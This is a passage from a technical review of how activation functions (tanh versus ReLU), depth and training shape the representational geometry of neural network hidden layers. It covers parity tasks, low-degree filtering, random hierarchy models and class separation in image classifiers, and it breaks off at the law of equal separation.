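Suppose, for example, that the centres are perpendicular and have unit length, so that an update from one centre changes only that centre's summed input. Let the unit start with w·x₁ = 0.3 and w·x₂ = −0.2. With ReLU, the slope is 1 at x₁ and 0 at x₂, so training changes only the first sum. If training adds 3 to that sum, the activities become 3.3 and 0, and the unit has specialised for cluster 1.

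The slope of tanh is largest at zero and shrinks in both directions, so both sums grow, but the larger one grows more slowly. After the same amount of training, the sums are 1.51 and 1.41, and the activities are 0.91 and 0.89. The within-class difference in activity has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.02.

The example also gives a rough estimate for a whole layer. Suppose the random starting weights put x₁ and x₂ above threshold independently, each with probability one half. Then, of the ReLU units that favour this class, a quarter end up responding to both clusters, half to only one and a quarter to neither. After long training, these units and their mirror images for the other class give the following geometry for noise-free centres.

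| Layer | Target alignment | Input alignment | Parallelism of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres before training | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Idealised ReLU layer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Idealised tanh layer | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

The two trained layers differ much more in parallelism than in target alignment, which matters for a later comparison.

The weights that Alleman and colleagues tracked in simulations followed this pattern. Tanh units moved towards the between-class direction from almost any starting point. ReLU units exaggerated whatever selectivity they started with, so some became label units and others came to prefer one cluster. Similarly, according to the editor's evaluation of *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, model brain circuits trained on two-way classification develop selectivity that depends on both the activation function and the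 initial connections.

With two labels, ReLU units specialise because of differences in their readout weights, and also because of random differences in their incoming weights. Alleman and colleagues gave the four clusters the labels (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). For a unit with positive readout weights to both outputs, the two error signals reinforce each other on the first and last clusters and cancel on the middle two. A tanh unit then responds positively to (1, 1), negatively to (0, 0) and hardly at all to the others, so its activity is roughly a sum of the two labels. A ReLU unit cannot respond negatively, so it comes to respond only to (1, 1). About half the units in the ReLU networks developed a preference for a single cluster in this way.

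### From XOR to equidistant clusters

Alleman and colleagues next used a parameter δ to vary how easily a linear readout of the raw input could separate the classes. The clusters form the square of the XOR problem at δ = 0 and the equidistant tetrahedron from before at δ = 1. Increasing δ from 0 to 1 gradually bends the square into the tetrahedron and raises the input-output alignment.

Once δ passed a small threshold, tanh networks discarded most of the input geometry. In ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually with δ, and clear traces of the input geometry remained at every value. The update rule explains both patterns. While a tanh unit's weighted sums are small, its slope is close to 1 for every input, so its weights drift along the between-class direction whenever one exists. ReLU units start out on for some clusters and off for others, and the share that ended up selective within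 a class fell only gradually as δ increased.

At δ = 0 the between-class direction vanishes, because x₁ + x₂ equals x₃ + x₄. Every unit then developed only within-class selectivity, and both tanh and ReLU networks had low target alignment, parallelism and CCGP.

An activation function that never decreases could not have done much better on XOR. A unit's summed input is lowest at one corner of the first class, higher at both corners of the second, and highest at the other corner of the first. Because the unit's activity never falls as its input rises, at most a third of its variance over the four corners can lie along the label. A unit that responds to only one corner reaches this limit. The label's share of the whole layer's variance is therefore also at most a third, and since four centred points span only three axes, target alignment cannot exceed 1/√3, or 0.58, however many units the layer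 has. The labels can still be perfectly readable at that limit, but a representation that closely resembles the XOR targets needs a second hidden layer.

### Training noise

Input noise also affects which geometry a network learns. Alleman and colleagues varied the noise during training but measured every network at the same noise level, so that differences in the scores would reflect the learned weights. As the training noise increased, tanh networks switched abruptly from the geometry of the targets to one closer to that of the inputs. The switch came at a higher noise level when δ was larger. This fits the account above, since noise makes it harder for a unit to learn a weak between-class direction.

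Noise changed ReLU networks less, and at first in the opposite direction. Moderate noise raised their target alignment and lowered their input alignment. Alleman and colleagues compared each unit's weights before and after training. They found that units with enough initial within-class selectivity always kept it when trained without noise, but some became label units when trained with noise.

A likely reason is that noise smooths the slope. The average slope of ReLU over a noisy cluster is the probability that an example from the cluster exceeds the threshold, and this probability is never exactly zero. A cluster whose centre is just below the threshold therefore still affects the weights during training. At very high noise, target alignment in the ReLU networks dropped again. Alleman and colleagues did not explain this drop, but suspected that the weights had picked up directions unrelated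 to the four centres.

### Which feature of the function matters

Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could explain these results. It levels off at both ends, and it is symmetric and nearly linear around zero, where most units start. Alleman and colleagues modified ReLU to separate the two properties, using tasks with 32 input clusters and a noise variance of 1.

Capping ReLU at 1 gives f(x) = min(max(x, 0), 1), which levels off on both sides but still has a kink at zero. In one experiment, networks with this activation function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. In another, shifting ReLU sideways so that its linear part included the origin increased target alignment, but only modestly. Two-sided saturation therefore seems to be the main cause of the difference, with behaviour near the origin making a smaller contribution.

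The capped function also shows a limit of the noise-free example. Its slope below zero is 0, like ReLU's, so a unit that starts with w·x₂ = −0.2 would also be stuck. With noisy inputs, some examples from cluster 2 land on the sloping part and pull the weights towards x₂, while more and more examples from cluster 1 pass the cap and stop contributing. So the capped function's tanh-like result probably depends on noise as well as saturation. Repeating the experiment with little noise would test this.

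### Larger tasks and image networks

The difference also held with more than four clusters. Alleman and colleagues generated random tasks with 8 or 32 clusters and different numbers of binary targets, and set each task's input-output alignment in advance. Target alignment always rose more steeply with input-output alignment in tanh networks than in ReLU networks. Parallelism also rose when there were few targets, but fell when there were many, because the targets then have low parallelism. CCGP mostly followed parallelism, but in several tasks with few targets, a large gap in parallelism produced only a small gap in CCGP, possibly because the classifier's task was easier.

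They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two standard photo datasets with ten classes each. One network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the other was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. To measure parallelism and CCGP, they merged the ten classes in pairs to make five labels, so each label contained two distinguishable groups, like the clusters in the small task. Tanh gave a more target-like final layer than ReLU in every combination of network and dataset, although the size of the effect varied. These experiments show that the difference also appears in realistic training, but they do not test whether the same mechanism produces it.

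### A theory for very wide layers

The update rule describes one unit at a time. To follow the kernel of a whole layer, Yang and colleagues extend their linear theory to an infinitely wide hidden layer with an activation function. They distinguish the preactivations, which are the summed inputs, from the activities, which are the function's outputs. They assume that the preactivations are normally distributed across units, and that the readout is always optimal, as in the linear theory.

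Let ν be the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of shape, so that a parallelism score of 1 means ν = 0 and a score of 0 means ν = 1. Each preactivation mode grows according to

dλ/dt = 2 · λ · x · r

Here x is the strength of the mode in the inputs. The factor r combines the remaining error with the slope of the activation function and replaces the target term of the linear theory.

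For erf, a function shaped much like tanh, the endpoint stays close to the linear solution. Yang and colleagues write it as erf(βz), where β sets the steepness. They prove that the preactivation parallelism converges to the linear value as β becomes small, if the readout penalty is weak enough. The units then operate mostly in the straight middle part of the curve. Numerical solutions at β = 1 with a weak penalty also resembled the linear theory, although the proof does not cover steep functions.

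ReLU behaves differently because its slope depends on shape and colour. A unit that is active only for red examples learns about shape only from red squares and red circles. Their difference is 2(v_S + v_SC), which contains the interaction as well as shape. The updates can therefore contain the interaction even when the targets do not. When the layer has perfect parallelism, r is the same for shape and for the interaction, so the mode that is stronger in the inputs grows faster.

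This gives a threshold. If the targets contain no interaction, ReLU preactivations reach perfect parallelism only when ν in the inputs is at most 1, which means an input parallelism of 0 or more. The exact result also requires that shape and colour be equally strong and that the targets and initial preactivations have no overall mean. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a factor ω instead of setting them to zero, the threshold is

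ν = 1 + 4ω/(1 − ω)²

It rises to about 1.5 at ω = 0.1 and to 9 at ω = 0.5, and disappears at ω = 1, where the function is linear.

Solving the equations of Yang and colleagues for a few cases shows how far ReLU departs from the linear endpoint.

| Input parallelism | Target parallelism | Linear layer | ReLU preactivations | ReLU activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
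| −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.46 | −0.34 |

In the first row, the targets have no parallelism, which lowers the linear layer's score to 0.5 but does not change the endpoint of the ReLU preactivations. In the last four rows, the targets are perfectly parallel, but the ReLU scores follow the inputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning with ReLU depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, which they offer as an explanation for the results of Alleman and colleagues.

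### The activation function weakens parallelism

The last column of the table is always closer to zero than the one before it. Yang and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training for both erf and leaky ReLU. The parallelism of the activities equals the parallelism of the preactivations times a factor between 0 and 1. They call this the attenuation law, and it led them to try removing nonlinearities from trained transformers.

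The reason lies in how the function acts on the kernel. In a very wide layer, each entry of the activity kernel is a power series in the corresponding entry of the preactivation kernel, and none of the coefficients is negative. Suppose the preactivations contain shape and colour in equal strength and no interaction. For two examples with shapes s and s′ and colours c and c′, the kernel entry is proportional to ss′ + cc′. Its square is

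(ss′ + cc′)² = 2 + 2·ss′cc′

which is a constant plus a pure interaction. The cube is 4(ss′ + cc′), which contains no interaction. The series for erf has only odd powers, so it preserves perfect parallelism in this balanced case. The series for ReLU also has even powers, and it reduces a score of 1 to 1/(π − 1), or 0.47.

This calculation changes the explanation of the earlier experiment with two labels and equidistant clusters. That task roughly corresponds to the second row of the table, where the ReLU preactivations end up with perfect parallelism. According to the theory, the gap between tanh and ReLU at the end of training would come entirely from the last step, in which ReLU removes the negative sums. Measuring parallelism before and after the activation function in the same networks would test this.

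The law also applies to XOR. The preactivations are linear in the inputs, so they contain none of the label mode, and the label's parallelism is −1. Multiplying this by a factor between 0 and 1 can raise it to zero at most, which agrees with the low parallelism that both kinds of network had at δ = 0.

The assumption of normally distributed preactivations is a serious limitation, because training can break it. A ReLU layer has perfect label parallelism in its activities if one group of units responds equally to clusters 1 and 2 and another responds equally to clusters 3 and 4. Yang and colleagues note that *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proved that the last layer has perfect parallelism at the global optimum of the loss. The value of 0.47 therefore applies to a particular distribution of units,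 and a ReLU layer can do better if its units organise differently.

### Different codes with similar kernels

van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied that organisation directly, with the same Bayesian method that they applied to linear networks. For each unit they ask which classes activate it, and they call this set of classes the unit's code. Their test case has 500 hidden units and 500 perpendicular inputs with randomly assigned classes.

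With a sigmoidal function, which rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends, the code is redundant, meaning that large groups of units share each code. In a task with three classes, most units responded to two classes, and a small group responded to all three. The set of codes depended on the target values. When the target was 1 for the correct class and 0.1 for an incorrect class, there was a group for each individual class and each pair of classes. Raising the lower target to 0.5 eliminated the single-class groups.

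ReLU networks learned a sparse code instead. Three of the 500 units became extremely active, one for each class, and the other 497 carried little information about the task. Saturation explains much of the contrast, because a sigmoidal unit cannot exceed 1 and so many units must combine to produce a large output, whereas a single ReLU unit's activation can grow as large as necessary. Linear units are also unbounded, but their code is graded, with every unit responding to all the classes at different strengths.

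The two nonlinear codes can still have the same kernel, because 250 units with activity 1 contribute as much to it as one unit with activity √250 (about 15.8). van Meegen and Sompolinsky found similar kernels for linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks on random two-class problems, and argued that a theory of representations needs more than the kernel.

Both codes also appeared in networks trained on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 2, and they carried over to new images. In a sigmoidal network trained on 100 photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10, the redundant code appeared for the training images but not for new ones. The codes therefore describe how a network fits its training data and do not guarantee that it has learned features that generalise.

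### Can both results hold?

Alleman and colleagues found that the activation function changes the kernel, whereas van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that it mostly changes how units produce a similar kernel. Part of this conflict may come from the measurements. In the idealised layers above, target alignment is 0.90 for ReLU and 1 for tanh, so the two kernels could easily look alike, even though label parallelism is half as high for ReLU as for tanh. With random labels on perpendicular inputs, there is also no second variable within a class, so parallelism and CCGP cannot be measured.

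Having many examples makes differences in alignment even harder to see. Suppose 500 perpendicular inputs have unit length and training adds a label pattern of strength b to every entry of the kernel. Target alignment is already 0.92 at b = 0.1 and reaches 0.996 at b = 0.5, so almost any network that has learned a moderately strong label pattern will score close to 1 on this task. But dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, because Alleman and colleagues still found a difference between the activation functions on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class.

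The readouts also differed. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sparse code, the few active ReLU units have readout weights that grow as the square root of the layer's width. Alleman and colleagues fixed every readout weight at +1 or −1 in their main experiments, which rules out this solution. Their control networks with trainable readouts could in principle have learned it, but these had almost the same geometry as the networks with fixed readouts, so the cause may be how the networks were trained.

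ReLU units trained by ordinary gradient descent from random weights can keep their initial preferences. The Bayesian method works against those preferences because it favours small weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its readout weight leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged, so the weight penalty is smallest when the two are balanced. The penalty is then proportional to the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the readout weight. For a class of m perpendicular inputs of unit length, this product is √m for a single unit that outputs 1 for every input. Using a separate unit for each input gives a total of m. With two inputs per class the totals are 1.4 and 2, and with 250 they are 16 and 250. A weight penalty therefore favours label units in ReLU networks, and the effect is stronger when each class has more examples.

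van Meegen and Sompolinsky point to the penalty too. They note that their method differs from standard practice in adding noise over long training and in using a penalty that depends on the size of the dataset. Networks trained without the noise still developed redundant or sparse codes, so they suggest that the penalty is the crucial ingredient.

A more general result supports this explanation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function yet have nearly uncorrelated kernels, even with the same activation function. Adding, duplicating or rescaling hidden features in ways that preserve the function still alters the kernel. Under certain conditions, however, choosing the smallest weights gives a unique geometry in which each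 feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Otherwise, the kernel can depend on where training started. This result compares networks that compute the same function, and it does not prove that small weights lead tanh and ReLU networks to the same kernel.

The existing experiments differ in task, readout and training method at once, so they cannot show which difference matters most. A more direct test would be to train tanh and ReLU networks on the four-cluster task with trainable readouts and a range of weight penalties. If the penalty is responsible, the label parallelism of the ReLU networks should rise towards that of the tanh networks as the penalty increases. If a gap remains after long training, the activation function must affect the geometry even when the weights are small and the starting point no longer matters.

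## Five and ten hidden layers: easy and hard tasks

When the targets have no linear relation to the inputs, as in XOR, a single hidden layer cannot closely match them. To see what further layers add, Alleman and colleagues trained networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers to convergence, using either tanh or ReLU, and measured target alignment and input alignment at every layer. They compared an easy task and a hard one, each with 32 input clusters and five binary labels. The examples were again cluster centres plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

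### How the two tasks differ

In both tasks the input-output alignment is zero, so no linear readout of the inputs can get any label right for all 32 clusters. Zero alignment means that Σ yᵢxᵢ = 0 for each label, where xᵢ is a cluster centre and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Since each label also has as many +1s as −1s, the conditions for a correct readout add up to a contradiction, as they did for XOR. Therefore, only the activation function can raise target alignment above zero.

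One task is harder because of the dimension of its inputs. In the hard task, the input kernel has rank 5, so the 32 centres span only five dimensions. Alleman and colleagues describe such inputs as the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five binary latent variables, and the labels as nonlinear functions of all five. Their example is parity, which is whether the number of variables equal to 1 is even or odd. If the variables are coded as ±1, parity is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, up to a sign. Only one labelling (and its reverse) is the parity of all five variables, so parity cannot describe all five of the task's labels.

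The easy task has inputs of rank 27, the highest possible with zero alignment, because every input direction must be perpendicular to all five labels and 32 − 5 = 27. (Subtracting the mean removes one more direction, so a strictly centred kernel would have rank 26.) At this rank, the labels require nonlinear combinations of only two input dimensions.

More input dimensions make the task easier because high-dimensional inputs already contain most of the combinations that a network would otherwise have to compute. Five bits have 31 different products, from x₁ on its own up to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. Suppose we choose five of these products as labels and give the network the other 26 as input coordinates. If one of the labels is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, it can be split into a pair of smaller products in 15 ways, such as x₁ times x₂x₃x₄x₅ or x₁x₂ times x₃x₄x₅. The other four labels are missing from the inputs, but each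 rules out at most one pair, so at least 11 pairs are left. The label is the XOR of the two inputs in any of these pairs. In the hard version, the network has to build the same label from x₁ to x₅ alone.

### How alignment changed with depth

Target alignment rose from layer to layer and input alignment fell. Because the input-output alignment is zero, part of the fall in input alignment necessarily follows from the rise in target alignment. In the final layer, tanh networks were more target-aligned than ReLU networks, especially on the hard task. The activation function therefore still has the effect in deeper networks that Alleman and colleagues had found with one hidden layer, where saturation kept tanh units from specialising within a class.

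The progression across layers also differed between the easy and hard tasks. Alleman and colleagues noted this but left the explanation to future work. One possible reason is that a hard task needs intermediate steps that target alignment does not measure.

### Five-bit parity built by hand

A small network that we construct by hand, without any training, makes this concrete. Let the activation function be the absolute value minus 1. A unit with the summed input x₁ + x₂ then outputs x₁x₂, because the absolute value of the sum is 2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. Three hidden layers can compute parity by multiplying features in pairs:

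- Layer 1 holds x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₅.
- Layer 2 holds x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅.
- Layer 3 holds x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

Over the 32 inputs, any two different products are perpendicular, so each product is a separate mode of equal strength. The alignment of two layers is then the number of products they share, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of products they contain. Layer 1 shares only x₅ with the inputs, so its input alignment is 1/√(3 × 5), or about 0.26.

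The same plan works with ReLU units. As in the XOR example, each multiplication takes two units, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), where u is the sum of the two features. A fourth layer with a single unit then isolates the label.

| Layer | Target alignment, absolute value | Input alignment, absolute value | Target alignment, ReLU | Input alignment, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.30 |
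| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

In both versions, target alignment stays at exactly zero for two layers, although each of those layers leaves one fewer multiplication needed to compute the label. Input alignment is also an unreliable sign of progress. In the first version it rises from layer 1 to layer 2 because x₅ makes up a larger share of the smaller layer. The easy task needs only one multiplication, so ReLU units built in this way would reach a target alignment of 0.45 in the first layer and 1 in the second.

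If trained networks worked like this, target alignment would start to rise later on hard tasks than on easy ones. But training need not find this solution, and others exist. Five ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough to compute parity from the sum s of the five bits:

label = −1 + ReLU(s + 5) − 2 ReLU(s + 3) + 2 ReLU(s + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 3)

This function zigzags between −1 and +1 over the six possible values of s. A linear readout gets every label right, yet the layer's target alignment is only 0.006, because most of the layer's variance follows s itself. Low target alignment in an early layer could therefore mean that the problem is unsolved, half solved or fully solved at that layer. Fitting linear readouts at each layer, both for the label and for products such as x₁x₂, would distinguish these cases.

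### Which steps the labels reveal

Parity can be split into easy steps, but a network that learns only from inputs and labels has to discover the first step before the later ones are in place. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory of when this is possible. They replace training with a simpler procedure, Neural Low-Degree Filtering, which is meant to approximate the features that gradient descent learns early on. If z is the current representation and y the label, each layer is built in two steps:

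1. Compute the label-weighted moment matrix C = E[y z zᵀ], whose entry for features i and j is the average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ over the examples. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, along with the direction E[y z], and project z onto them.
2. Multiply the projections by random weights and apply an activation function. The result is the representation for the next layer.

After the last layer, the procedure fits a linear readout. The eigenvectors of C are the directions v in which the squared activity (v·z)² correlates most strongly with the label, positively or negatively. Because v has unit length, a feature scores well only if it is predictive and prominent in the current representation.

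For the label x₁x₂, the only nonzero entries of C are the two that pair x₁ with x₂, and both are 1. The eigenvectors are the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The two ReLU units used x₁ + x₂ to solve XOR. The filter therefore finds the right features for a product of two bits, even when the input also contains many irrelevant bits.

For five-bit parity, C is zero on the raw bits. Its off-diagonal entries are averages of y·xᵢ·xⱼ, which is the product of the other three bits, and its diagonal entries are averages of y. These averages are all zero. E[y x] is also zero because each entry averages a product of four bits, so the filter has nothing to select. The same is true after the first stage of the construction, when the label is still a product of three features. C becomes nonzero only after the second stage, when two features remain. The labels therefore give no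 guidance towards either of the first two stages. In the idealised easy task, by contrast, C has nonzero entries for at least 11 pairs of input coordinates from the start.

The result for parity depends on using the raw bits. A random ReLU expansion of the bits contains x₅ and a weak trace of x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the product of these two is the label. C is therefore small but not exactly zero when the expansion comes first, as it does in the experiments of Dandi and colleagues. When the five relevant bits are hidden among many others, detecting such a weak signal takes far more examples. The hard task of Alleman and colleagues has only 32 clusters, which a training set can easily cover, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain its difficulty. However, a weak early signal could still slow training or lead to another solution.

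### How filtering follows from gradient descent

Dandi and colleagues derive the filter for networks that start from very small weights, with each layer's weights much smaller than those of the layer below, and that train one layer at a time. Early in training, a unit with incoming weights w then changes by approximately

Δw = η·a·(σ′(0)·E[y z] + σ″(0)·C w)

where η is the step size, σ is the activation function and a is a number set by the random starting weights of the later layers. The first term moves all units along the same line. The second multiplies w by C at every step, so the parts of w along the eigenvectors grow or shrink exponentially, at rates proportional to the eigenvalues. Since a is positive for some units and negative for others, large negative eigenvalues matter as much as large positive ones.

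Neither activation function from the experiment fits this derivation well. ReLU has a kink at zero, so σ″(0) does not exist. For tanh, σ″(0) is zero, so the term with C disappears unless biases move the units away from the centre of the curve.

A second argument in the same paper does not assume tiny weights. It expands the average gradient by polynomial degree and assumes that a random starting direction has little overlap with any particular high-degree pattern, because the number of such patterns grows rapidly with degree. This argument can apply to ReLU. For tanh, however, the term with C still vanishes when the inputs are symmetric around zero. The filtering theory therefore does not explain why tanh networks ended up more target-aligned than ReLU networks on the hard task.

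### A two-level target with known sample sizes

To calculate how much depth can help, Dandi and colleagues use a target with two hidden levels. The input x has d independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first level consists of d^ε hidden variables, each a random polynomial of degree q in x. The second level is a single number, a quadratic function of those variables, and the label is a fixed function of that number. When q = 2, both levels are quadratic, so the label depends on x mainly through polynomials of degree four.

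A method with fixed features, such as kernel regression, needs about d^(2q) examples before it does better than guessing, while the filter needs about d^(q+ε). For d = 100, q = 2 and ε = ½, there are ten hidden variables, and ignoring constant factors, the fixed-feature method needs about 100 million examples and the filter about 100,000.

Finding the hidden variables before fitting the label reduces the number of examples needed. The filter begins with a random nonlinear expansion of x, which gives it roughly d^q independent polynomials of degree q. The label is approximately quadratic in the hidden variables, so C is nonzero in their directions. A direction stands out from sampling noise when the number of examples exceeds roughly D/ρ², where D is the number of candidate dimensions and ρ is the correlation between the label and the squared feature. Here D is about d^q, and ρ² is about 1/d^ε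 because the label's variance is shared among d^ε variables. Once the filter has found the hidden variables, the remaining task is a quadratic problem in d^ε dimensions.

Dandi and colleagues simulated this model with d between 80 and 140. Near the predicted number of examples, the test error dropped, the recovered features came to match the hidden variables, and the leading eigenvalues of C separated from the rest. The expansion used a ReLU function without its constant and linear parts, which helped the method somewhat because it suits a quadratic first level. The simulations also used ε = ½, but the proof for q = 2 covers only smaller values.

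Features are rarely equally important. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026) study a version in which feature strengths follow a power law. They prove that a spectral method designed for this target recovers a feature of strength a once it has about d^q/a² examples, so a feature half as strong needs four times as many. The remaining error is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of the features not yet recovered, so many abrupt recoveries add up to a smooth learning curve. If trained networks behave similarly, the geometry of a hidden layer should depend on dataset size as well as on the task, because only the strongest intermediate features can be recovered from a small dataset.

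### A test on photographs

Dandi and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by using it to distinguish animals from vehicles. In fully connected networks, it had lower test error than both ridge regression on the pixels and a three-layer network with random features, so the directions it selected were useful. The error was lowest when the filter kept an intermediate number of directions. That number stayed the same or increased as the training set grew, as expected if weak directions can be distinguished from noise only with more data.

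They also predicted how many images each direction would require. To test this, they repeated the procedure on 100 random subsets of each size and compared the eigenvectors with those from the full set of 60,000 images. The overlap rose sharply near the predicted sizes, although they say the prediction concerns only order and approximate scale.

Gradient descent found some of the same features as the filter. In a fully connected ReLU network with four hidden layers, Dandi and colleagues compared the eight strongest directions of each weight matrix with those the filter selected. When they trained one layer at a time, the overlap grew in whichever layer was being trained, then stayed roughly constant. When they trained all layers together, the overlap no longer grew in clear steps. The filter therefore describes layer-by-layer training better than joint training, which is how most networks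 are trained.

In convolutional networks, the filter produced colour and edge detectors in the first layer without any gradient descent, and responses to more specific patterns in later layers. But this is a favourable case, because photographs of animals and vehicles differ in simple statistics such as colour and contrast. Success here is weak evidence that the filter would work on tasks that resemble parity.

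### Which hierarchies split into learnable steps

Parity has a hierarchical structure, as many tasks do, but the labels do not reveal its steps. The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps to identify what a task needs besides hierarchy. It is a simplified model of data such as language, where sentences consist of phrases and phrases of words. The label is a symbol at the top of a tree. One of m equally likely rules rewrites it as a string of s symbols. Each of these symbols is rewritten in the same way, and after L levels the resulting s^L symbols are the input. Strings that come from the same parent symbol are called synonyms. No string has two possible parents, so the input always determines the label.

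Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a deep network needs about m^L examples to learn such a task, and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 64 examples for the deep network and 65,536 for the shallow one. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove the part about deep networks, up to smaller factors, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Their convolutional network has L layers and groups the symbols as the tree does, but it has to learn the rewriting rules from inputs and labels alone.

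Training starts with the layer nearest the input. This layer takes the first string of s symbols, expands it with fixed random features and learns to predict the label by ridge regression. A short string rarely determines the label, so the output approaches the probability of each label given that string. Synonymous strings have identical label probabilities, so the layer maps them to nearly the same point. The next layer can then treat each group of synonyms as one symbol and repeat the process one level up.

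The number of examples needed depends on how much the label probabilities differ between strings that are not synonyms. For random rules, the difference ℓ levels below the label is about m^(−ℓ/2). Detecting a difference of size δ takes about 1/δ² examples, so the layer nearest the input needs about m^L. In this model, every stage produces features that correlate with the label, so target alignment is above zero from the first layer, unlike in the parity construction.

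Ren and colleagues generalise the argument into three informal conditions that together are sufficient for learning a hierarchy one layer at a time:

- The label correlates with the lower-level features.
- A lower layer can fit this signal without also fitting parts of the target that belong to higher layers.
- Fitting the signal produces features that later layers can reuse.

Parity fails the first condition even though it fits the tree exactly. Let the symbols be + and −, let + become either ++ or −−, and let − become either +− or −+. With L levels, the label is the parity of 2^L bits. Knowing any one pair of neighbouring bits leaves both labels equally likely, so the first layer cannot learn that ++ and −− are synonyms. For depth to be useful for learning, each level of the hierarchy must therefore also correlate detectably with the label, as usually happens when the rules are chosen at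 random.

### Where full gradient descent goes further

Neural Low-Degree Filtering selects the features of each layer once and never revises them. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat gradient descent when there were few images or few training steps, but gradient descent overtook it with a larger training budget. Dandi and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent being able to keep refining features throughout the network.

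A single pass can miss a bit that the label depends on, as it does with x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. On the raw bits, the only nonzero entries of C pair x₁ with x₂, so a filter that keeps two directions discards x₃. Later layers can compute x₁x₂ but cannot recover x₃. With full gradient descent, the first layer can still change after the network has learned x₁x₂. The remaining error, x₁x₂x₃, is then the product of a learned feature and a single input bit, so the gradient can bring x₃ back into the first layer. Dandi and colleagues mention such staircases, in which an easy part of the target leads to a harder one, among the effects their theory leaves out.

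Training can also correct mistakes in earlier layers after later layers have begun to learn. Ren and colleagues point to earlier work on deep quadratic targets that violate their second condition. If lower layers absorb part of the signal that belongs to higher layers, training each layer separately leaves an error that no later layer can repair, but updating the lower layers again can remove it.

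Gradient descent does not overcome every limit of the filter in this way. Dandi and colleagues note that changing the loss function or reusing examples can effectively replace the label y with some function g(y), which sometimes reveals directions that y hides. This does not help with parity on raw bits, because the label takes only the values +1 and −1. Any g(y) can therefore be written as a + by, so the new moment matrix is a times the identity matrix, which favours no direction.

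Training all layers jointly is harder to analyse, but Bruna (2026) proves in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* that it can learn a hierarchy. The input is a table of numbers with K indices, each running from 1 to d. The target function has K layers, each of which takes weighted sums along one index, using the same d weights everywhere, and applies an activation function. A network of the same form, trained by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples, recovers the target's weights from about d^(K−1) examples if it starts from a favourable point. The probability of such a start does not shrink as d grows.

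A spectral method needs about d^⌈K/2⌉ examples (K/2 rounded up). This matches gradient descent for K = 2 and K = 3, but with four levels gradient descent needs d³ examples and the spectral method only d². Bruna's proof also requires the activation function to have a nonzero average slope over normally distributed inputs, which leaves a linear component of every level in the output. The absolute-value function in the parity construction has an average slope of zero, so the result does not apply to that construction.

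## Image classifiers: how much each layer separates the classes

The intermediate steps of parity and the random hierarchy model can be listed in advance, but nobody has such a list for classifying photographs. Studies of image classifiers therefore usually use a simpler measure, the distance between classes at each layer relative to the spread of images within each class. An influential study found that every layer improves this ratio by about the same factor. Later work found this equal improvement only under some training conditions, and many networks have late layers that keep improving the ratio while accuracy hardly changes.

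### Separation fuzziness

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, start from two matrices. Let xₖᵢ be a layer's representation of the i-th training image of class k, x̄ₖ the mean of the nₖ images in that class, and x̄ the mean of all n images. The between-class and within-class variance are then

- SSb = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ
- SSw = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

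and the separation fuzziness is

D = Tr(SSw · SSb⁺)

SSb⁺, the pseudo-inverse of SSb, divides by the between-class variance along the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all other directions. D is small when images lie close to their own class mean compared with the distances between the means.

Suppose two equally large classes have means at +m and −m along some line, with within-class variance σ² along that line. Then D = σ²/m². If each class is normally distributed along the line, a threshold midway between the means classifies a fraction Φ(1/√D) of images correctly, which is 84% at D = 1 and 98% at D = 0.25.

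D depends only on means and variances, so it can miss other kinds of structure. In the XOR problem, for example, both class means lie at the centre of the square, so there is no between-class variance to compare with the within-class variance.

### The law of equal separation

He and Su trained fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They shrank the pictures to 10 × 10 pixels, used 1,000 of them and tried three versions of gradient descent. In all nine trained networks, log D fell almost in a straight line from layer to layer, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. In symbols,

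D_ℓ ≈ ρ^ℓ · D₀

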